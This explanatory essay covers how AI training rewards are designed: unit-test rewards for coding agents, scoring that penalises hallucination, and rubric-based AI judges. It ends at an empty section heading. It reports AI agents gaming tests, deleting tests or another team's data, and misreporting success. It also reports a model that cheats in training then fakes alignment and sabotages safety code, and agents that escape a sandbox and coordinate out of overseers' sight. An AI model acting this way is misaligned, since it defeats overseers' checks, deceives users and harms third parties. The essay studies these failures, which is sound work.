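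## Passing automatic tests as a reward for coding agents

A developer can check code by running it, without relying on a person's opinion of whether it looks right. Such opinions can be wrong; by the end of Wen and colleagues' experiment, students were accepting nearly half of the incorrect programs. An automatic test takes seconds, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasively the author explains the program. Developers therefore train *coding agents*, AI systems that write and run code on their own, partly with *verifiable rewards*. These rewards come from a mechanical check instead of a person or a reward model. Similar checks exist for mathematics and for factual questions with one right answer.

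Verifiable rewards in AI training resemble the output counts that employers take from sales records or ticketing software. Both are little affected by a judge's prejudices, but they measure only what somebody decided to check.

### From a bug report to a reward

Suppose the support company's software sometimes sends reminders to customers whose tickets are already closed. The company gives a coding agent a description of the bug and a copy of the software. The agent reads the code, changes it and reports that it has finished. A program then runs a set of *unit tests*, short pieces of code that each check whether the software gives an expected result. Some reproduce the bug, so they fail until somebody fixes it. Others check that existing features still work. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

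Developers can build such tasks in large numbers from the history of open-source projects. Somebody reports a problem, and somebody else proposes a change to the code, called a *pull request*. The project's *maintainers* then decide whether to *merge* the change into the official version. According to The Decoder, AI companies regularly cite SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes from twelve popular projects, to show progress. The research institute Epoch AI explains that the benchmark uses only merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests. Those tests can then check an agent's attempt at the same bug.

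A real fix and a change that merely satisfies the tests both earn 1, so reinforcement learning strengthens each according to how often it turns up among the attempts that pass. Suppose an agent uses a shortcut that always passes in 1 per cent of its attempts, and works honestly in the rest. If an honest attempt passes with probability p, then

share of passes that used the shortcut = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99p)

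About 2 per cent of the passes use the shortcut when p is 0.5, but about 91 per cent do when p is 0.001. Training on very hard tasks therefore mostly strengthens the shortcut.

The tests are deficient if, for example, none of them covers a ticket that a customer has reopened. They are contaminated if the agent can pass them without fixing the bug, perhaps by writing code that works only for the cases they check. *Reward hacking* is the usual name for scoring well on the working target without serving the true one.

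### The argument for learning from outcomes

Silver and Sutton (2025) make the strongest case for such rewards in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to rewards based on human ratings because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert might reject a health plan that would have worked better than his own, and an agent that learns from his judgments can't discover strategies he fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards, which measure the consequences of what an agent does. People can still supply these, for example by judging a recipe after eating the cake, not just reading the instructions.

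Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated 100 million more by interacting with software that checks proofs, which is more than any team of raters could have read.

But formal proofs are an unusually favourable case. The software checks every step, so its result settles nearly everything about whether the proof is correct, provided the formal statement matches the intended one. Unit tests check a program in only some of the situations it will meet. Other grounded signals are worse. Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes cost, likes and visits, and the hospitals, Facebook and OpenAI all had trouble with measures of this kind.

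Silver and Sutton suggest addressing this by combining several signals to suit each user's goal, then using the user's satisfaction to correct the combination. For someone who wants to get fitter, the signals could include heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Silver and Sutton compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they notice someone gaming them, and they concede that it does not guarantee perfect alignment.

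In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the alignment researcher Byrnes (2025) agrees that future agents will learn mainly from experience but expects the plan to fail. An agent rewarded for steps recorded by a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for passing unit tests could replace the tests. When developers spot such failures now, they change the reward and retrain the agent. Byrnes thinks this will keep working until agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what they are doing.

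His prediction is about agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement learning. He thinks today's language models get most of their tendencies from human writing, so evidence about them can't show whether the prediction is right. A more immediate problem is that relying on user satisfaction brings back the ratings that grounded rewards were supposed to replace. A user who can't read code may be satisfied with an agent that wrongly reports success.

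### Passing the tests and getting merged

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how often projects would accept code that passes its tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 reported problems. Five models had written the pull requests, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one. They decided whether they would merge each change and gave their main reason if they would not.

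METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged at the time. The maintainers accepted 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34 per cent, for example, becomes an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' adjusted merge rates averaged about 24 percentage points below their test scores.

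The adjustment resembles the one psychologists make for disagreement between supervisors, and it has a similar weakness. It assumes that maintainers reject good AI changes as often as good human ones. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the baseline and make the AI changes look worse.

The comparison is AI's closest equivalent to the studies of supervisors' ratings and measured output, and here too each measure missed something. Some changes that passed the tests were too long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the software or did not solve the reported problem, which are faults the tests were supposed to catch.

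The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, which METR could not run on old versions of the projects, so they might have overlooked bugs that a test would find at once. Their standards were also partly subjective. They rejected nearly a third of the human fixes, although they considered about 85 per cent of those fixes to be at least four-fifths of the way to mergeable. When METR counted every AI change that reached this four-fifths mark as a success, the models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

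Failing the tests was much better evidence that a change was bad than passing was that it was good. Maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 reported problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change. A company can therefore use the tests to discard bad changes and have people review those that pass. A reward of 1 for passing is based on the less reliable result, since a change that passes may still be bad.

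METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. They had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The models are also more than a year old. The study followed up a smaller comparison, in which METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks. In the new data, test scores rose about 10 percentage points a year faster than merge rates, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

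### How often agents take the shortcut

An agent whose code fails a review may simply have made a mistake. To measure cheating, researchers need tasks where they know what the shortcut is. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three kinds of machine-learning task, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the agent has to predict a number y for each record in a table, where

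y = part predictable from the record + offset for the customer + noise

In the first kind of task, each customer's results include a different random offset, which no model can work out from the rest of the record. But the same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can get an excellent public score by averaging each customer's earlier results. This doesn't help on a hidden test that contains only new customers. The second kind of task has near-copies of the test records in the training data. The third contains only noise, so the honest result is 50 per cent accuracy.

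AI judges classified 57.1 per cent of the runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5 per cent with repeated customers, 72.5 per cent with near-copies and 16.3 per cent with noise. Across models, it ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Agents cheated more with 100 records (70.7 per cent) than with 100,000 (47.9 per cent), perhaps because honest modelling is harder with little data.

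Some of this may not have been cheating. In half of the runs, the instructions asked only for a high public score, and a data scientist who expected the same customers to return might reasonably look up their history. But in the other half, the instructions warned against these shortcuts, and the rate was still 54.0 per cent. In most of the runs that the judges counted as cheating, the agents had identified the shortcut or questioned the method.

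Newer models vary enormously. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. These are some of the 20 models' results:

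| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

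In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using, without touching any test, and it did not report the deletion. Claude Opus 4.6's rate on BaitBench and Claude Opus 5.5's rate here are far apart, but the tasks are too different to tell how much of the gap is improvement.

Both projects used artificial tasks, whereas *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions. It found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it could not convert. At that rate, a programmer who runs 50 sessions a week can expect about one such case a week.

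### When cheating spreads

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, gave evidence that reward hacking may affect a model's behavior beyond the tasks where it was rewarded, which makes it a greater worry. The researchers started with a model trained to predict text and taught it about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks that could be passed with these cheats.

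The model learned to cheat on the tests, as expected. It also began to misbehave where there was no test to pass. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to accept its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

The researchers then told the model in its training instructions that the shortcut was acceptable in that setting, a technique they call *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to cheat on the tests, but the cheating no longer led to the wider misconduct. Since the tests rewarded the same behaviour either way, the difference must have come from what the model had learned about that behaviour.

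*The Cheating Machine* (Bordoloi, 2025) compares reward hacking to a student handing in pages of filler after discovering that the teacher marks essays by word count. If the teacher had announced that only length mattered that day, the student has followed an odd instruction. But if the teacher asked for a good essay and still gave the filler full marks, the student has learned that he can ignore what the teacher asks for. A model likewise learns from its reward what its developers wanted as well as how to score, and it may apply that lesson elsewhere. The economic models of bonuses leave this out because they treat a worker's preferences as fixed and cover only how pay redirects effort.

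The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheats and chose tasks vulnerable to them. Faisal reports that Anthropic published further research in August 2026 in which, again, models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions and knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid also moved agents to a new problem with an empty record. Of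 those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen only an empty record.

The agents seem to have taken the acceptance of a cheat as a sign of what was wanted, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because most also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. For many of them, seeing a cheat was apparently enough. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

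In July 2026, during a cybersecurity benchmark that was not designed to study cheating, OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

### Repairing the tests

OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change and may fail a different solution that works equally well. People can screen out such tests before anyone uses them. Reviewers did this for SWE-bench Verified, and METR found a wrongful rejection on only one of 27 problems, which suggests that the reviewers largely succeeded. This screening helps keep good code from failing, but it doesn't stop bad code from passing, which was the larger problem in METR's study.

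Hidden tests catch some of the bad code. On BaitBench's two prediction tasks, the typical increase in error from the public test to the hidden one was 1.005 in runs that the judges counted as cheating and 0.012 in the others. The judges had seen these scores, so the figures partly reflect how they reached their verdicts. A developer who keeps the hidden test out of training can use it to catch shortcuts that pass the public test. If the developer includes its results in the reward, training will also strengthen any shortcut that passes both tests.

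Telling agents not to cheat takes less effort but is unreliable. The warning in BaitBench reduced reward hacking by an average of 6.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

Stricter instructions reduced cheating more in a study by the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. But some instructions made four of the models cheat more, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for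 solutions to probing the system that ran the test.

Kouremetis audited the record of every run, and so could tell which passes were honest solutions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, urges other evaluators to search such records for cheating and share what they find. In its own work, NIST used software to find suspicious runs and had people confirm each case, but it warns that the software may have missed some. Auditors also have to decide what information an agent was allowed to use. NIST counts it as cheating when an agent solves a task with information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates.

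Inoculation prompting leaves the tests unchanged and limits what a model learns from exploiting them. This may prevent wider misconduct, but a model that exploits the tests still doesn't fix the bug.

None of these repairs would have satisfied the METR maintainers who rejected working code for its quality. A developer can add automatic checks for formatting or length, but whether the next programmer will find the code easy to change is a matter of judgment, and even maintainers of the same project may disagree. METR adds that maintainers' standards could shift as agents write and review more of the code.

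## Right-or-wrong scoring and models that guess

A pass-or-fail test gives 0 both to a coding agent that submits a broken fix and to one that admits it couldn't find the bug. Most tests of language models' knowledge also give the same score to a wrong answer and to "I don't know". People usually want a chatbot to tell them when it doesn't know something, but these tests give it no credit for doing so. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring helps explain why chatbots still make things up. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

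"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), all of them wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn.

### Where the falsehoods come from

In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It soon learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them. If a birthday is missing from the training text, a model that imitates the text well will still supply a date, because a date usually comes next.

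Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Half of the statements come from the training text and half are random errors. A language model can do the sorting if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. They prove that, roughly,

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

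The full result subtracts two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often things occur in the text. For facts without a pattern, the lower limit on the error rate is about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, which is a way to estimate how many the text missed. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

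This holds even if the training text contains no errors, but only for models that have only been pretrained. Later training could in principle remove the problem, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theory also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 framework behind this work, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

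### When guessing pays

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. A model that guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays can expect 10 right answers and 3,640 wrong ones, and it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time.

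Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. Then

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 90 per cent sure gains 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6. At exactly 75 per cent, answering and declining score the same on average.

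School examiners have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. A penalty of a quarter of a point is much milder than a penalty of 3. On a question with five options, it makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, but a student who can rule out one option should still guess.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers on the benchmarks that developers already use, and stating in the instructions the confidence level t above which a model should answer. It argues that adding separate tests for hallucination would do less, because a model that admits uncertainty would still lose points on all the other benchmarks.

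### Nine benchmarks out of ten

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong scoring was. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, the larger set of coding tasks from which SWE-bench Verified comes. The exception was WildBench, in which an AI judge scores replies out of 10. The judge is instructed to give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, but 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so saying "I don't know" might still score lower than a partly invented answer.

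Ten benchmarks are a small sample. One of the leaderboards belongs to a project with hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But the ten include several that OpenAI and Google use to advertise new models.

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, is slightly more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their paper published in *Nature*. They also tried telling the models to make their best guess because only right answers would count.

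| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| OpenAI's figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

If one point were deducted for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51 on OpenAI's figures. The last two rows show that o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from guessing more often, since GPT-5-mini overtook it once both were guessing. They also suggest that GPT-5-mini had been right to abstain, since only about 9 per cent of its extra guesses were correct, assuming its other answers stayed about the same.

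SimpleQA records unanswered questions separately from wrong answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* says that an ideal model would answer as many questions as possible correctly while minimizing wrong answers. But developers often report only the accuracy.

### How much scoring explains

Developers may use right-or-wrong scoring as a reward in training or to decide which models and methods to keep. The *Nature* paper tests the second use with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined to answer. This method reduced errors in all four models but also cut their accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it raised their scores by 7 to 23 points.

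The experiment shows an incentive, but not how often developers have acted on it. OpenAI itself says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues also report that once the instructions stated the scoring rule, the method helped even with no penalty for errors. But in that case they had changed the method to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining, so the result doesn't show that a model could decline without losing points.

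*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that telling models about a penalty for wrong answers mostly doesn't stop them guessing, which suggests that they don't guess only because they expect right-or-wrong scoring. Leading models told of penalties as high as 100 points typically declined less than 1 per cent of questions and got more than 10 per cent wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that did this would lose more than 9 points per question on average, while a model that declined everything would score 0. The four models in the *Nature* experiment did decline more often as the stated penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 they would all still have scored better by never answering.

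Training may have taught the models to guess, or they may be bad at judging when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. This fits their argument that later training can make the problem worse, but the chart cannot separate the effect of right-or-wrong scores from the effect of other rewards. For instance, rewarding the assertive answers that human raters prefer would have a similar effect.

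Some hallucinations have little to do with rare facts or scoring. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and found one. Models also invent references to books and articles, even though real references tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes Anthropic research on one model in which a circuit for "I don't know" was on by default. A familiar name could switch it off even when the model didn't know the answer.

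None of this measures how much scoring and pretraining each contribute to made-up answers. Most plausibly, pretraining produces the false answers, and later scoring affects how often the model gives them instead of answering "I don't know".

### Training with a penalty

Researchers can test this more directly by changing only the reward. In *TruthRL* (2025), a wrong answer scores −1 and an admission of ignorance scores 0, whereas the ordinary reward used for comparison gives both −1. Under the new reward, the model declined one group of questions more and more often and another group less and less often, so it was not simply learning to refuse. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) also rewarded admitting uncertainty more highly than answering wrongly. The model Qwen3-8B rarely declined questions before this training, but afterwards it declined 55.2 per cent of those on one benchmark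 and 27.5 per cent on another.

Such rewards can also teach a model to give up too early. Many of these experiments use a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question and strengthens the ones that beat the group's average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20 per cent of its attempts, and the rewards are 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. Answering earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model learns to decline. Once every attempt declines, they all earn the same reward, so none beats the average and the model stops learning about that question, even if more practice would have taught it to answer correctly. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" and reports that a fixed three-way reward drove a small Llama model into it early in training.

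Several groups have tried to avoid the trap by varying the reward for declining. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of AI systems that search for information before answering, first estimates the model's chance p of getting each question right. Declining then earns 1 − p, with a deduction if the model declines too often overall. Answering earns p on average, so this reward has a built-in threshold of 0.5, above which answering earns more than declining. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward during training based on the model's several attempts at each question. This modestly improved on a fixed three-way reward, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets without losing accuracy.

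*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) gives credit for "No Answer" only when the question has no answer. This discourages needless refusals, but when a question has an answer that the model lacks, declining still earns 0 and guessing can only help.

The experiments therefore support the claim that the reward affects how often a model guesses, but they don't show that any one penalty is right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination, so a developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer hallucinations.

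### Who chooses the threshold

Suppose the support company's chatbot saves $5 when it answers a question correctly and nothing when it passes the question to a human agent. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs $5, the penalty is 1 and the chatbot should answer when it is more than 50 per cent sure. If a wrong answer about a warranty costs $45, the penalty is 9 and the threshold is 90 per cent. The customer, who has to wait for an agent or pay for the repair, might choose different thresholds.

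Kalai and colleagues agree that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user. They would rather state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary one, so that every model is given the rules. A test with several stated thresholds can show whether a model adjusts its behaviour to the stakes. But users rarely state a threshold, as they acknowledge in the *Nature* version. A model could follow every stated rule and still misjudge the stakes when a customer just asks about a warranty. Their scheme also doesn't account for partial answers, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday.

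In some fields, such as law, invented answers do serious harm. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations.

### Benchmarks that penalise errors

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer neither adds to the score nor subtracts from it, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent.

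Artificial Analysis also reports a *hallucination rate*. Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of, for example, declining to answer. A model that knows little can do well on this measure by declining nearly every question. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest reported rate, at 1 per cent.

By March 2026 the company had included AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several benchmarks. A model that often guessed could still come first. In May, according to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 led the index with an accuracy of 57 per cent on AA-Omniscience and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, which means it got about 37 per cent of all the questions wrong.

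Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a later version of the index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the total and avoiding hallucinations for 5 per cent. The index still scores a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey, as right or wrong. A legal benchmark outside the index gives no credit for any piece of work that contains a material hallucination. The rules have begun to change, but most of the index still gives no credit for admitting ignorance.

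The new hallucination component can also lower a model's index score when the model gives more right answers and no more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest main score, 67, so it gets about 12 per cent of questions wrong. Those errors are about 57 per cent of the 21 per cent it doesn't get right, and this share is its hallucination rate. If it correctly answered another 1 per cent of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, its errors would be 12 out of 20 and its hallucination rate would rise to 60 per cent. In the index it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose about 0.14 for hallucination.

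## Written rubrics and AI judges

Right-or-wrong scoring works for a question about someone's birthday, but medical advice can be accurate and still be badly explained and missing an urgent warning. Developers can ask people for an overall opinion of such answers, but people tend to reward flattery. Many developers now write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have an AI model, called an *AI judge*, check each answer against it. Psychologists tried a similar fix for supervisors' ratings in the 1960s.

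### Anchored rating scales

Early rating forms might ask a supervisor to score "leadership" from 1 to 4, perhaps with "satisfactory" printed under the 2. Supervisors had to decide for themselves what leadership was and how much of it was satisfactory. Many psychologists blamed this vagueness for halo effects and lenient scores.

In 1963 Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall published a method for building *behaviourally anchored rating scales*, which they had tried with head nurses. One group of nurses named the qualities that mattered in the job and gave examples of good and bad conduct for each. A second group matched the examples back to the qualities, and the psychologists dropped any that the nurses did not match consistently. Nurses then scored the remaining examples, and the ones they scored similarly became the anchors printed along the scale. At the support company, the top of a scale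 for handling angry customers might read "finds the cause of the complaint and rings back when promised", and the bottom "transfers the call to get rid of it".

In 1972 Blanz and Ghiselli went further and removed the scale from the form. The rater saw a shuffled list of examples and marked the worker as better than, equal to or worse than each one. Somebody else worked out the scores.

In 1991 the National Research Council reported a professional consensus that changing the format of rating forms had no consistent effect on halo, leniency or reliability. Research on how raters think suggests this is because a supervisor's general impression of a worker also affects what he remembers of the worker's conduct, which a better form can't correct. Training supervisors to observe and encouraging them to keep diaries didn't improve ratings dramatically either.

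An AI judge sees the whole answer and doesn't have to remember months of someone's work, so rubrics might succeed where anchored scales failed.

### From a checklist to a reward

Suppose the support company writes a rubric for the customer who dropped her phone and wants a free repair. A judge model decides whether a reply meets each criterion, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

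The company tries the rubric on two replies:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the warranty excludes drops | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Offers to book a paid repair | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains how to back up the phone first | 2 | No | Yes |
| Sympathises with the customer | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.7** | **1.0** |

Reply B is much longer, and its backup instructions are wrong. The customer follows them and erases her photos. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, because the reply does explain how to make a backup, but Reply A would have helped her more.

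The company could add a criterion worth −5 for instructions that destroy data. If it still divides the total by 10, Reply B falls to 0.5 and Reply A scores higher. But someone has to foresee this mistake, and the judge needs enough knowledge of phones to detect it.

### HealthBench and *Rubrics as Rewards*

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, made rubrics a common way to test medical AI. Physicians wrote criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations about health, and GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), OpenAI compared the judge's verdicts with physicians' on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did on five of seven themes. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that matters to a patient.

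In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a training method. Physicians' time is expensive, so for most of their experiments they had a language model read a reference answer to each question and write 7 to 20 criteria from it. The model marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of the method, a judge checked each response against the criteria one by one, with weights from 0.3 for optional to 1.0 for essential. In the other, which worked better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10.

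In one comparison, they trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others:

| What the judge had when scoring answers in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
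| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

The rubrics helped, and those written by the model were about as good as those written by physicians if the model had a reference answer to work from. But just showing the judge a reference answer produced most of the gain. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from the trained model learning what that judge accepts. Their method still brought smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions, where marking hardly depends on a judge.

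Rubrics also seem to make AI judges agree better with people, which anchored scales failed to do for supervisors. Gunjal and colleagues asked judges of various sizes to choose between an answer that practitioners had approved and a deliberately worsened one. Every judge did better with a rubric, and the smallest improved most. *RubricsTree* (2026) used a branching set of yes-or-no criteria to judge health advice. Its agreement with six experts who had not helped write the criteria was 0.88, compared with 0.29 for an existing method that used broad principles.

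### Published principles as criteria

Developers can also judge answers by general principles. In 2022 Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, in which a model decides which of two answers better follows a written principle, and a reward model learns from those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents on how their models should behave. A developer can give a judge the relevant passage and ask how well an answer follows it. A judge applying a principle such as "be honest even when the truth is unwelcome" would favour an answer that tells the customer her warranty doesn't cover drops.

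A general principle such as "be honest" applies even to questions that nobody foresaw, but the judge has to work out what honesty requires in each case. A specific criterion is easier to apply but covers fewer cases. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found this trade-off in medical rubrics. More specific criteria gave the judge concrete facts to check and helped it tell good answers from bad ones, but they couldn't cover every clinically relevant error.

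In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a rubric for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. *ClinAlign* (2026) combined the two approaches by having a model use general health principles to write a rubric for each question. On the same 7,034 training questions, these rubrics worked as well as ones that doctors had edited, and sometimes slightly better. The doctors' edits had improved on the first drafts, so expert knowledge still helped, but doctors didn't have to check every rubric.

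### Twelve AI judges as raters

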